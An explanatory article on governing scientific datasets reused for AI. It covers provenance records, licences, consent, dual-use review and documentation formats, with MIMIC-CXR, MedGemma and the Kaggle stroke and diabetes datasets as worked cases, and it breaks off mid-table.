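# Dataset governance for AI: provenance, licensing, consent and dual-use review in the reuse of scientific data

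## What it takes to reuse a scientific dataset

Dataset governance is the rules, contracts and records that determine who may use a dataset, for what purpose and on what terms. It has become a concern in artificial intelligence (AI) because AI models learn from examples, and hospitals, laboratories and companies already hold many examples that they gathered for other reasons. Reuse means using a dataset for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Training or testing an AI model on hospital X-rays is reuse, because the hospital took the X-rays to treat patients.

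Four questions decide whether such reuse is acceptable:

1. Can anyone trace where the data came from, who made it, how, and what has happened to it since? That record is the dataset's provenance.
2. Do the usage rights cover the plan? They may come from a licence, a standing permission that applies to everyone, or from a data use agreement, a contract between the holder of the data and a named user or institution.
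3. Did the people whom the data describe agree to this kind of use?
4. Has anyone reviewed the risk of misuse? Data with legitimate scientific uses that could also help someone cause serious harm are dual-use data.

The people who hold the answers are rarely the same, as the route of one much-used dataset shows.

### From a Boston hospital to a trained model

MIMIC-CXR is a collection of chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. The patients came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) reports 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients. Other papers, including *Competence-based Multimodal Curriculum Learning for Medical Report Generation* (2022), give the number of patients as 64,588. The difference of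 791 patients probably comes from a different release or counting rule, and a good provenance record would show which.

Hospital staff made the images and reports while treating patients, and a team from the hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later turned them into a research database. Neither group asked the patients for consent. The ethics boards of both institutions approved the database and waived the consent requirement. According to *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, they did so because the work did not affect anyone's care and the team had removed all protected health information.

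That removal leaves de-identified data, which are records about people without names and other direct identifiers, although someone may still manage to re-identify a person. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lists 18 kinds of identifier that must be removed, such as names, locations and serial numbers. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe how they did this for a companion database from the same hospital. They gave each patient a random number and shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which hid the true dates but preserved the intervals between events. Two algorithms then searched the free text, and anything either one flagged was replaced with underscores. Such software still misses some identifiers. In MIMIC-CXR, a manual check of 2,238 reports found eight identifying items that the automated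 method had missed, according to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*. The team removed those eight, but if the checked reports were typical, the full set would contain roughly 800 more.

A data steward is the person or body that holds a dataset and decides who may use it and on what terms. Here the stewards are the hospital and MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology. They release the data through PhysioNet, a repository that stores the files and vets applicants. Access is controlled, meaning that only approved people can get the data. Under the MIMIC project's instructions, a researcher must complete a course in research on human subjects, become a "credentialed user" and sign the data use agreement. Signers promise PhysioNet that they will not try to identify anyone, will not share access, and will use the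 data for scientific research only. Either side may end the agreement at any time, but the signer's duties continue.

In May 2025 Google released MedGemma, a family of models that take in medical text and images and produce text. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists MIMIC-CXR among the public datasets used to develop the models, alongside private collections that Google licensed or gathered itself. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its output better fits a set of examples called the training data. Developers hold back other examples, the test data, to measure performance on unseen cases. The official split of MIMIC-CXR has 368,960 training samples, 2,991 validation samples for tuning during development, and 5,159 test samples. A test score means little if the test examples were also used in training. Google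 warns of this risk and advises developers to check MedGemma on data that is not publicly available.

Regulators act mostly near the start of this path. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* (Clayton, Rose and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the United States, HIPAA does not apply to data that meets its de-identification standard, and the federal rules on human research exempt large amounts of clinical data. After that, the steward's contract mostly governs how the data is used. Regulators can still step in later, as under Justice Department rules issued in January 2025, which prohibit anyone from knowingly sharing Americans' health data with people or institutions in certain countries. But Clayton and colleagues observe that the most powerful parties, the sponsors and investigators, have made most decisions, and that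 patients have had little say.

### One answer does not settle another

MIMIC-CXR has a well-documented origin and written terms of use, but it has a waiver instead of consent. Other datasets have different strengths and gaps.

In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million annotated photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had posted them under Creative Commons licences, which are standard public permissions to copy a work on stated terms. But photographers can license only their own rights. The people in the photographs had not agreed to have their faces used in face recognition research, and a copyright licence could not give that consent for them.

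Access terms can restrict reuse even when participants have given informed consent. AI-READI, one of four datasets that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded under its Bridge2AI programme, contains eye scans, glucose readings and survey answers from people who gave such consent. Registered users can download the public version for diabetes research, but anyone who wants the same data for another disease has to apply to a Data Access Committee and sign a data use agreement. A contract can also exclude commercial use, and then a company has no right to build a product on the data even if every participant would have agreed to it. The NIH generally expects its grantees not to put industry at a disadvantage, and it has to approve any "not-for-profit only" limit, including one in the consent form.

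A dataset can have clear provenance, rights and consent and still be unsafe. Suppose a laboratory records which genes a pathogen switches on as it becomes able to cause disease. The laboratory documents every step, owns the results and has no human participants, but the data could still help someone make the pathogen more dangerous. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, a scale for grading biological data by risk, are meant to address this concern. A dataset can also be easy to obtain without having a known origin. Researchers have trained clinical prediction models on datasets from Kaggle, a public data-sharing site, without being able to establish whose records they were.

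### FAIR and "AI-ready" data

Much of the effort to make scientific data reusable has gone into how they are formatted and described. The best-known standard is the FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), which grew out of a 2014 workshop in Leiden. Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, meant them for software as much as for people. Findable data have a permanent identifier and a rich, searchable description, or metadata. Accessible data can be retrieved through a standard protocol, which may include a login and an authorisation step, and the metadata should outlast the data. Interoperable data use shared formats and vocabularies, so that a program can combine them with other data. Reusable data, in the wording reproduced by the University of Exeter, have a clear and accessible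 usage licence and a link to their provenance.

Data can be accessible in the FAIR sense without being open. Wilkinson and colleagues regard closed, sensitive personal data as highly FAIR if the holder publishes good metadata and clear rules for requesting access. A clear licence can also be restrictive. GO FAIR's *R1.1*, a guide to the licensing clause, describes its subject as "legal interoperability", which means stating usage rights so that people and machines can understand them. A licence that plainly forbade AI training would meet the clause in full.

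FAIR therefore covers provenance and usage rights. The paper mentions consent only in passing, as one of the constraints that software might check before using a file. Misuse is relevant to the paper's own example, in which a researcher wants to compare gene-activity data from a pathogen grown under conditions that bring out its ability to cause disease. Wilkinson and colleagues raise questions on the researcher's behalf about search tools, formats, permission, licence and citation, but not about who else might find the data.

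"AI-ready" is a newer and looser term. Norori, Albornoz and McBride (2025), in *Data and AI for science*, written for the International Science Council, use it for data that someone has properly collected, cleaned and structured before training. It is slow work, and data scientists report spending up to 80 per cent of their time on it. Clark, Caufield and colleagues (2026), in *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data*, set a higher bar for the Bridge2AI datasets. They call FAIR alone "insufficient" and assess a dataset on seven dimensions:

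- FAIRness;
- provenance;
- characterisation, meaning a full description that includes known biases;
- ethics;
- pre-model explainability, meaning a datasheet that draws the other information together;
- sustainability, meaning long-term storage;
- computability.

Under ethics they want explicit licence terms, intended uses that match the participants' consent, and named people who are responsible for review.

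This is about as close as dataset readiness comes to permission to reuse the data, but it only records decisions that someone else has to make. A metadata field for consent is useful only if consent has been obtained. None of the seven dimensions specifically addresses misuse.

MIMIC's files are documented and machine-readable, and a few lines of code can send a batch of patient notes to a commercial language model. But the data use agreement prohibits sharing the data with third parties, including through such programming interfaces, as PhysioNet reminded users in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025). The notice leaves room only for services that do not keep the data, train on it or allow humans to review it. PhysioNet adds that it cannot verify any provider's practices, and strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines.

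The term "publicly available" is confusing because in this literature it often means available to anyone who qualifies and signs a data use agreement. *Platelet trajectory patterns and 28-day mortality in ICU stroke patients* calls MIMIC-IV "publicly available" and gives this as part of the reason the study needed no individual consent, although the researchers needed credentialing approval to access the data.

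### Higher stakes and harder reversals

Mistakes in handling clinical data can harm participants who had no part in them. Clayton and colleagues report that some participants fear harm to themselves or their families from research data, especially data on psychiatric disorders, drug use, or reproductive and transgender care. Neither HIPAA nor the federal research rules give a person harmed by a privacy breach the right to sue, though some states have begun to do so. Repositories often lack the staff and legal tools to monitor users, and Clayton and colleagues doubt that temporarily suspending an offender's access is much of a deterrent. The breach at UK Biobank, a British health study of half a million volunteers, showed that approving users before granting access does not remove the problem.

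Companies face a different kind of loss when they share proprietary research data, because part of its value lies in competitors not having it, and a company cannot take back a disclosure. Private holdings are also harder for outsiders to check. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists, among the additions to Google's newer model, 605,732 chest X-ray examples from "a large hospital system based in India" and 282,963 CT examples from a US network of outpatient centres. It names neither source, so outsiders don't know whom to ask about consent or contract terms.

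Errors are also harder to undo in AI than in most other research. An epidemiologist who should not have used a set of records can delete the file and withdraw the article, and usually only a table of averages survives. AI work tends to leave much more behind, starting with copies of the data. Largely the same group that built MIMIC-CXR also released MIMIC-CXR-JPG, with converted images and structured disease labels, and a different team made Chest ImaGenome from the same X-rays, with detailed annotations of regions in each one. *CRRG-CLIP* (2025) joined all three through shared identification numbers. Some of the images are now in general circulation. The MIMIC-CXR team confirmed in 2024 that the agreement covers those too, so *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* replaced its pictures with similar ones from another dataset.

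Deleting a dataset does not change a model already trained on it, and the model's weights can retain traces of individual records. Clayton and colleagues point to membership inference attacks, which let a user work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and to experiments in which language models reproduced passages of their training text. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) therefore advise treating any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and sharing it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source data.

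Access rules for models vary. One model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is open only to users who accept a credentialed health data licence and prove that they have had research-ethics training. According to the *MedGemma model card* on the same site, users must accept Google's own terms to access MedGemma, and requests are "processed immediately". This is not necessarily a breach, since PhysioNet's text is guidance and a steward can always give a developer separate permission. However, readers cannot tell from the model card which terms governed Google's use of MIMIC-CXR.

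Developers also reuse weights from one model in the next. Google built MedGemma 1.5 around the first MedGemma's image encoder, which had been trained on de-identified chest X-rays, and left the encoder unchanged. It also added 39,968 training examples from Chest ImaGenome. The technical report attributes that dataset to IBM Research, but the X-rays are those of the Boston patients. Google encourages other developers to adapt the models with their own data. To be certain of removing one patient's influence, a developer would have to retrain without that patient's record. Google could do this for its own models, but not for the versions that others have downloaded and adapted.

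## How the origin of a dataset is recorded

A developer can trace a model back to the patients whose data it was trained on only if everyone who handled the data recorded what they did. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a common vocabulary for such records. Newer formats for describing AI datasets have adopted it.

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines PROV's three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a printed book or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and may be a person, organisation or piece of software. The relations between them have past-tense names, such as "used" and "wasGeneratedBy", because a provenance record covers only what has already happened.

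### One dataset as a graph

Suppose a hospital wants to release CT scans for AI research and to enlarge the set with scans from a public collection. Five activities lead to the release.

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | none | 12,000 raw scans | Radiographers |
| De-identification | Raw scans | 12,000 cleaned scans | Software, run by a data engineer |
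| Filtering | Cleaned scans | 9,400 selected scans | Research fellow |
| Merging | Selected scans; version 2.1.0 of a public collection of 3,000 scans | 12,250 merged scans, without 150 duplicates | Research fellow |
| Release | Merged scans | Version 1.0.0 of the new dataset | Data repository |

In a simplified form of PROV's written notation, the filtering step takes five statements:

```
used(filtering, cleaned_scans)
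wasGeneratedBy(selected_scans, filtering)
wasAssociatedWith(filtering, research_fellow)
actedOnBehalfOf(research_fellow, hospital)
wasDerivedFrom(selected_scans, cleaned_scans)
```

The fourth statement matters if something goes wrong, because under PROV an organisation that delegates work keeps some responsibility for the result. The fellow can also attach the exclusion rules as a "plan", PROV's term for the procedure an agent intended to follow.

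W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) draws entities as ovals and activities as rectangles, with arrows pointing from later items to earlier ones. Following the arrows back from version 1.0.0 leads to the merge of two sources. One can be traced through filtering and de-identification to the hospital's scanners. The other is the public collection, which can be traced further only if its makers kept their own provenance record.

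PROV lets people state that one thing was derived from another, but W3C leaves open how to decide whether a derivation exists. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, if every scan in the public collection had been a duplicate, the merge would have used the collection, but the release would not have derived any scans from it. PROV also lets people describe the provenance record itself, including who wrote it, so that readers can judge whether to trust it.

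### Tying the graph to actual files

The hospital needs checksums and version identifiers to connect these statements with real files. A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. The usual method, SHA-256, gives 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing one pixel produces a completely different code. If the hospital lists a checksum for every file at each step, anyone with a copy can recalculate the checksums to see whether they have the same 9,400 scans that went into the merge.

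A version identifier, such as 2.1.0, names one fixed state of a dataset that changes over time. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which the industry consortium MLCommons publishes for its Croissant metadata format, recommends using version numbers and checksums together, because a publisher can forget to change the version number after editing a file, but the checksum will change anyway.

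A checksum can change even when the picture stays the same, for example when an X-ray is converted to another image format or a folder is compressed again. The files in MIMIC-CXR-JPG cannot be matched to those in MIMIC-CXR by checksum, so a reader needs a written statement that one dataset was derived from the other. For datasets that grow every day, MLCommons advises publishers to leave checksums off files that are still changing and to keep the same version number if the only change is new data. Two teams that train on the same version a month apart could therefore use different records, unless both filter by date.

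People also make mistakes when they fill in these fields. In the specification's opening worked example, based on the image dataset PASS, the SHA-256 fields contain 32-character codes, half the correct length, so no file could match them. Anyone who can edit a metadata file can also replace its checksums, so some projects add tamper-evident logs.

### Datasheets, Croissant and RO-Crate

Few dataset creators write PROV statements by hand. Most use a documentation format, and the three best-known ones cover different parts of the history.

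In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that a dataset's creators write a datasheet for it, answering questions in ordinary prose about its motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions include who collected the data and whether the people concerned knew about the collection. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read all the questions before collecting anything, so that they can still change their plans. They did not mean the questions as a checklist, and creators may skip any that do not apply.

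A datasheet is therefore the best place to explain why the fellow excluded 2,600 scans. However, it has no fixed link to particular files, and software cannot easily use it. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of datasheets and similar documents, which rely on free text without a standard structure. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) adds that a datasheet's questions on maintenance do not specifically address the dataset's security.

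Croissant describes a dataset in a structured file that training software can read. The file has fields for the dataset's name, creator, licence and publication date, the location of its files and the type of data in each column. Jain and colleagues added responsible-AI fields, which cover how people collected and labelled the data, who the annotators were, the intended uses, known limitations and sensitive information.

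Version 1.1 of Croissant, published in January 2026, added support for PROV. Publishers can now attach provenance to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, for example to name the person who labelled each image. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, says that this allows a complete chain of custody, but that depends on publishers using it. The specification requires a licence and a creator, recommends a version number and PROV statements, and makes file checksums optional, so a Croissant file can be valid without recording where the data came from.

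Croissant 1.1 can also express conditions of use in code, so that software can check whether a planned use is allowed. In one example in the specification, the policy permits general research according to the text, but the code underneath permits only health, medical or biomedical use. A program would therefore apply a narrower policy than a person reading the text would expect.

*Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* describes an RO-Crate (Research Object Crate) as an archive of all the items that contributed to a research outcome, with their identifiers, provenance and relations. The hospital could put its scans, de-identification script and exclusion rules in one crate. A metadata file describes the crate as a whole and, according to the *RO-Crate Metadata Specification 1.1.2*, can also describe individual files and the software and equipment that produced them.

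RO-Crate 1.2, announced in the eScience Lab's *RO-Crate specification 1.2 released* (2025), allows a "detached" metadata file that is not stored in a folder with the data. This could suit a hospital that can publish a description of its scans but not the scans themselves. The most useful contents, the scripts and workflows that generated the files, are again optional, since the *RO-Crate 1.2 Specification Quick Reference* lists them as something a crate "may" include.

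| Format | What it covers best | What it omits or leaves optional |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Reasons for collecting the data, methods, intended uses | Links to exact files; answers that software can read |
| Croissant, core fields | File locations, structure, creator, licence | Version, checksums and origin are optional |
| Croissant, responsible-AI fields | Collection, labelling, limitations, sensitive content | Optional unless a publisher or conference demands them |
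| RO-Crate | Files together with the scripts and equipment behind them | File-level detail is optional; no set questions about bias or consent |

### Where the record breaks

Two reviews show how often such records are incomplete. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers from the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The sample consisted of all the dataset papers from 2021 and 2022 and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) studied 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023, with 458 tasks in total. The organisers of these competitions publish medical images, teams build algorithms for a task such as outlining a tumour, and other researchers often keep using the images for years.

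Undocumented filtering is hard to discover because the released files contain no trace of those left out. The hospital's checksums cover only the 9,400 scans that remain, so they cannot show what was in the other 2,600. If the fellow dropped every scan that looked blurred, the dataset may have too few patients who were in too much pain to lie still, and a good test score would not apply to them. Reinke and colleagues found that selection criteria were missing for 49 per cent of tasks, the type of scanner for 43 per cent, a description of the study population for 41 per cent and any account of de-identification for 40 per cent.

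Wu and colleagues found similar gaps at NeurIPS. In 136 papers, or 57 per cent, the researchers used data that others had generated, and 120 of these papers used publicly available sources. But the descriptions often relied on vague verbs such as "collecting" or "exporting", so a reader cannot tell whether the team downloaded a finished dataset or scraped a website and cleaned the results. Datasets that researchers collected themselves, in 72 papers, were much easier to trace.

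Merging datasets can also make it unclear which source each sample came from. Wu and colleagues had trouble tracing a significant portion of the "remix" datasets because the creators had picked samples by hand or documented the process poorly. In the hospital's case, the fellow needs to keep a column that shows the source of each scan. Without it, nobody could later remove the public scans if their steward withdrew them, or check whether the two sources shared patients.

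A simpler failure occurs when a user downloads a dataset and posts it on another site. The new page has a new uploader and date, and it doesn't show the original source unless the user mentions it. PROV has a relation for copies, which it calls "alternates" of each other, but somebody has to state it. Checksums could help to match copies, but in *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) found that platforms do not always provide useful ones. They uploaded seven open datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle, and the automatically generated files had placeholder links, or one checksum for a whole archive instead of a more useful one for each file. Missing sources matter a great deal in medicine. Under TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, authors should describe where their data came from.

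Relabelling changes the answers a model learns from but not the images, so the images' checksums still match. A reader therefore needs to know who made the new labels and how. Reinke and colleagues found a full annotation protocol for only 40 per cent of tasks. The organisers of 27 per cent gave no clear information about the annotators' expertise, and those of 74 per cent did not report how far annotators disagreed. Of the 41 papers in the NeurIPS review that relied on crowd workers, 13 did not name the recruitment platform.

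Synthetic data, which a program generates, make the chain longer. Wu and colleagues counted 39 papers with synthesised datasets, a category that includes heavily transformed originals, and two of these did not describe how the creators had sampled the data. Since 2026 NeurIPS has required authors to state whether a dataset contains synthetic data, and in its guidelines it asks them to document the generator, or the prompts or starting examples. The statement is a single yes or no for the whole dataset, so if the hospital added 1,000 artificial scans to its 12,250 real ones, "yes" would be correct but would not help anyone separate them. Croissant allows a label on each scan but does not require one. The generator also learned from an earlier dataset, which the guidelines do not specifically cover.

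Even a complete record is of little use if its links no longer work. Wu and colleagues had to use search engines to find several datasets because they could not find the web addresses in the papers. The creators of one medical dataset had switched off downloads by May 2024 to comply with policy changes. Hosting is part of the cause, as 44 papers used personal or laboratory websites and 32 used Google Drive, and most such hosts do not keep version histories. Reinke and colleagues found that 3 per cent of tasks had a dead competition website. Of the 398 tasks with interpretable licence information, 8 per cent had a licence for data that users could no longer obtain.

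Some dataset creators publish only a list of links, partly to avoid copyright problems. The image collection LAION-5B works this way. A checksum can show that the list hasn't changed, but the pictures behind the links can still change or disappear.

Neither review covers datasets published after 2023. A newer study, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), compared the documentation of public datasets on several repositories. The sections on uses and motivation were the most complete, while those on collection and processing were the least complete and often had no information. This pattern fits the older results.

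NeurIPS has tightened its rules on documenting datasets. Datasheets accompanied 48 per cent of the papers from 2021, 62 per cent from 2022 and 53 per cent from 2023, although Wu and colleagues regard these as minimum figures because some authors may have posted datasheets elsewhere. The conference later required a Croissant file for new datasets, and for 2026 it added responsible-AI fields. According to Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, these fields should reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions. Authors now have to name the source datasets and describe collection, preprocessing and annotation, and NeurIPS may reject a submission that omits this information.

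This is an improvement for one conference, but a wrong answer in the right format could pass the checks. An online tool tests whether the Croissant file is valid and complete and whether the data will load, and reviewers check that the responsible-AI answers are present. Outside the conference, the fields are mostly voluntary. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now have Croissant metadata, but the main hosting platforms fill in only the core fields automatically, so the figure is probably a better measure of how many datasets have file descriptions than of how many have recorded origins.

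### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the most detailed legal duties for recording a dataset's origin. Its Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems trained on data, including many medical devices. Developers' data management must cover where their training, validation and test data came from, how the data were collected and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Recording the purpose makes reuse easier to identify. For example, if a hospital recorded the purpose as "diagnosis and treatment", training a model on the data is a different purpose. Article 10 also covers preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and merging.

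Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that a developer must write, and it mentions datasheets by name. The datasheets must describe the provenance of the training data, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled and cleaned. Developers must keep this documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but they do not have to publish it. AI systems that exist solely for scientific research are exempt.

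These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate duty under Article 53 of the EU AI Act. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, on a template from the European Commission. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

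The template calls for the names of large public datasets but allows a general description of private ones that are not publicly known. Google's phrase "a large hospital system based in India" would probably be enough. A patient or researcher can therefore use the summary to find out which public datasets went into a model, but it will often not help them identify clinical data from a private partner.

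The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025), a report from a non-profit that campaigns for better use of government data, calls the lack of a comprehensive framework "a critical governance gap" and notes that federal agencies have more than 1,700 uses for AI. It recommends provenance requirements for federal AI systems, procurement and funded research. Since January 2023 the NIH has required grant applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, including the documentation that will accompany it, but these plans cover future data and do not record what happened to existing datasets.

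Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, when the data were collected, any cleaning or processing, whether the data include personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Because the law requires only a high-level summary, developers do not have to link its statements to specific files.

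### Who does the work

People often object that documentation takes time and brings little reward, and they have a point. Jain and colleagues describe most datasets as expensive one-off efforts, and creators often move on once the data are released. Of the imaging competitions, 34 per cent had no associated publication. When organisers did write a paper about the competition, it appeared a median of 1.6 years after the opening, by which time some of the people who remembered the exclusion rules may have left.

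Documenting a dataset may earn more citations than people assume. Papers that described the competition data received a median of 22 citations a year, slightly more than the 20 for papers about the competitions themselves. This does not prove that documentation attracts citations, because organisers with a popular dataset are probably more likely to write about it.

Software can do much of the work of describing a dataset. Croissant Baker, a tool built by Al Attrach and colleagues, reads a folder of files and writes the Croissant description without sending anything to an outside service. This is useful for hospitals, whose data use agreements often forbid the upload that Hugging Face or Kaggle would need. The team tested the tool on more than 140 datasets. It processed the full MIMIC-IV database, almost 10 gigabytes, in 13.3 seconds, whereas writing one description by hand takes an estimated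 15 to 30 minutes. It produced valid files for 24 of 25 NeurIPS datasets, and its data types matched those in the authors' own files for 97.9 per cent of the fields compared.

However, the tool automates the part that was already quick. It can calculate checksums, count rows and identify each column's type from the files, but a person still has to supply the description, the intended uses and the responsible-AI fields. The tool also cannot reconstruct earlier steps. If the hospital ran it on the final folder, it would find 12,250 scans and no sign that there had been 12,000 raw ones, or that some came from elsewhere. When Al Attrach and colleagues write that their output has "full provenance", they mean the licence, the citation and the publication date.

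Automatic capture could cover more if it started earlier. If the fellow filters with a script, the software can log the script, the input files, the output files and the time, and an extension of RO-Crate can record such runs. This would cover most of the table above with little extra effort. It would not cover a scan that someone deleted by hand, the reason for an exclusion rule, or what the patients were told. Someone at the hospital needs to record these in a few sentences on the day, which takes far less work than trying to find out years later.

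## Clinical models trained on data of unknown origin

People have tried years later to find out where some widely used health datasets originated, and failed. Several of these datasets came from Kaggle, a platform Google bought in 2017, where anyone can upload data for others to practise on or use in competitions. Kaggle had 28.5 million registered users by the end of 2025, according to *From PhysioNet to foundation models*. It relies on uploaders to say where their data came from.

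In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, that other researchers had used to build clinical prediction models. These models estimate the chance that a person has a disease or will develop it. Each row in the datasets is supposed to describe a patient. The stroke dataset has columns for age, body mass index (BMI), smoking status and other traits, and one for whether the person had a stroke.

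Gibson and colleagues judged the documentation against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for such models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) set out its 27 main items in *TRIPOD+AI statement* after two rounds of surveys and a consensus meeting. Among other things, authors should state the source and collection dates of their data, the number and location of the centres, who was eligible, how they defined the outcome and which ethics committee approved the study. Both Kaggle datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where Gibson is a doctoral student. Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

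A score of zero does not show that the data are wrong. Collins and colleagues warn that their checklist is not a tool for appraising quality, and a careful hospital could post excellent data and forget to describe them. The datasets' contents gave more direct cause for doubt. According to *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, an article on Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, they contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Real clinical tables usually have many gaps, because staff skip tests and patients decline to answer. The stroke table has 5,110 rows and 12 columns, and only about 200 of its roughly 61,000 cells are empty, all in the BMI column.

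Neither sign proves that someone invented the patients. Duplicates can come from a careless merge, and an uploader may have deleted incomplete rows. Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify that either dataset is authentic, and that this is reason enough not to use them in research or practice.

### From the tables to the clinic

Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed prediction-model studies that used the two datasets. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, the teams came from 32 countries and made practical recommendations in 67 per cent of the stroke articles and 80 per cent of the diabetes articles. Most of the studies had no ethics statement.

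Three models had evidence of use in clinical practice. They are probably the ones that Retraction Watch describes. One group wrote that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third that it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. These are the groups' own statements, and they do not show how many patients the models affected. Developers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when The Medical Republic reported on the study. Caltech and the University of Southern California hold a medical device patent that cites one of the models. Gibson and colleagues found no citations in policy documents.

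Some authors supplied the missing origin themselves. According to Retraction Watch, two papers attributed the stroke data to clinics in Bangladesh, another to clinical volunteers and another to electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, and at most one of these attributions can be right. A copy of the table on the data-sharing site IEEE DataPort, titled *Stroke Prediction Dataset*, lists the origin as "Confidential Source" and limits the data to educational use.

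The models also appear in 86 review articles, where the origin of the data is even harder to see. One systematic review, *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, lists ten articles with data from Kaggle, three with electronic health records and two with disease registries. Some of the ten may have used other Kaggle datasets, but a reader could easily mistake ten similar results for ten independent findings. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney disease models, separately recorded which studies had reused the same dataset to avoid counting repeated tests on one set of records as replication.

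### The case for using the data anyway

Gibson and Barnett, the study's senior researcher, raised their concerns on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. Naeem Ramzan, the corresponding author of one of the papers, defended the choice of dataset by listing 25 other articles based on it and writing that "it remains a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation". *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2026 because the authors could not provide information about the provenance or accuracy of the data.

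Ramzan's argument has some merit for a narrow purpose. A team testing whether one algorithm runs faster than another, or copes better with data in which few people have the disease, does not need data from real patients, and using a popular dataset makes results easier to compare. Kaggle takes a similar position. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are legitimate on the site, but "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making".

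Some researchers keep to that limit. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that it cannot confirm whether its 1,000 records came from real patients, and treats the data only as a benchmark for methods. TRIPOD+AI allows for this, since Collins and colleagues ask authors to say when they do not know something. But most of the 125 studies went on to recommend their models for patients, and the defence that the data are only a benchmark does not cover that.

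Popularity is also weak evidence of quality, because each new user adds to it. In July 2026, a preprint on stroke prediction justified using the table by its appearance in more than 100 research articles. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, that figure came from Barnett's team, which had counted the articles to warn against the data.

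### Why a good test score does not help

Developers often answer doubts about their data by pointing to the model's accuracy on records not used in training. But for most of these models, those records came from the same file as the training data.

In December 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a model for detecting strokes from people's faces. One of its two training datasets was a Kaggle collection that, according to its creator, showed 1,024 different patients. Barnett and Gibson ran reverse image searches and found that many of the photographs showed people with Bell's palsy. Others showed children, and several showed film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. Bell's palsy is a paralysis of the facial nerve that usually weakens one side of the face, including the forehead, whereas a stroke usually leaves the forehead working. The two conditions need different treatment, and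 a stroke is an emergency.

Suppose a team trains a model on such a collection, in which every "stroke" photograph actually shows Bell's palsy, and the model learns to identify stroke by a slack forehead. The numbers below are invented. The team sets aside 200 photographs for testing, and a hospital later tries the model on 200 people who arrive with a drooping face.

| People | Number | Model's answer is "stroke" | Answers counted as correct |
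|---|---|---|---|
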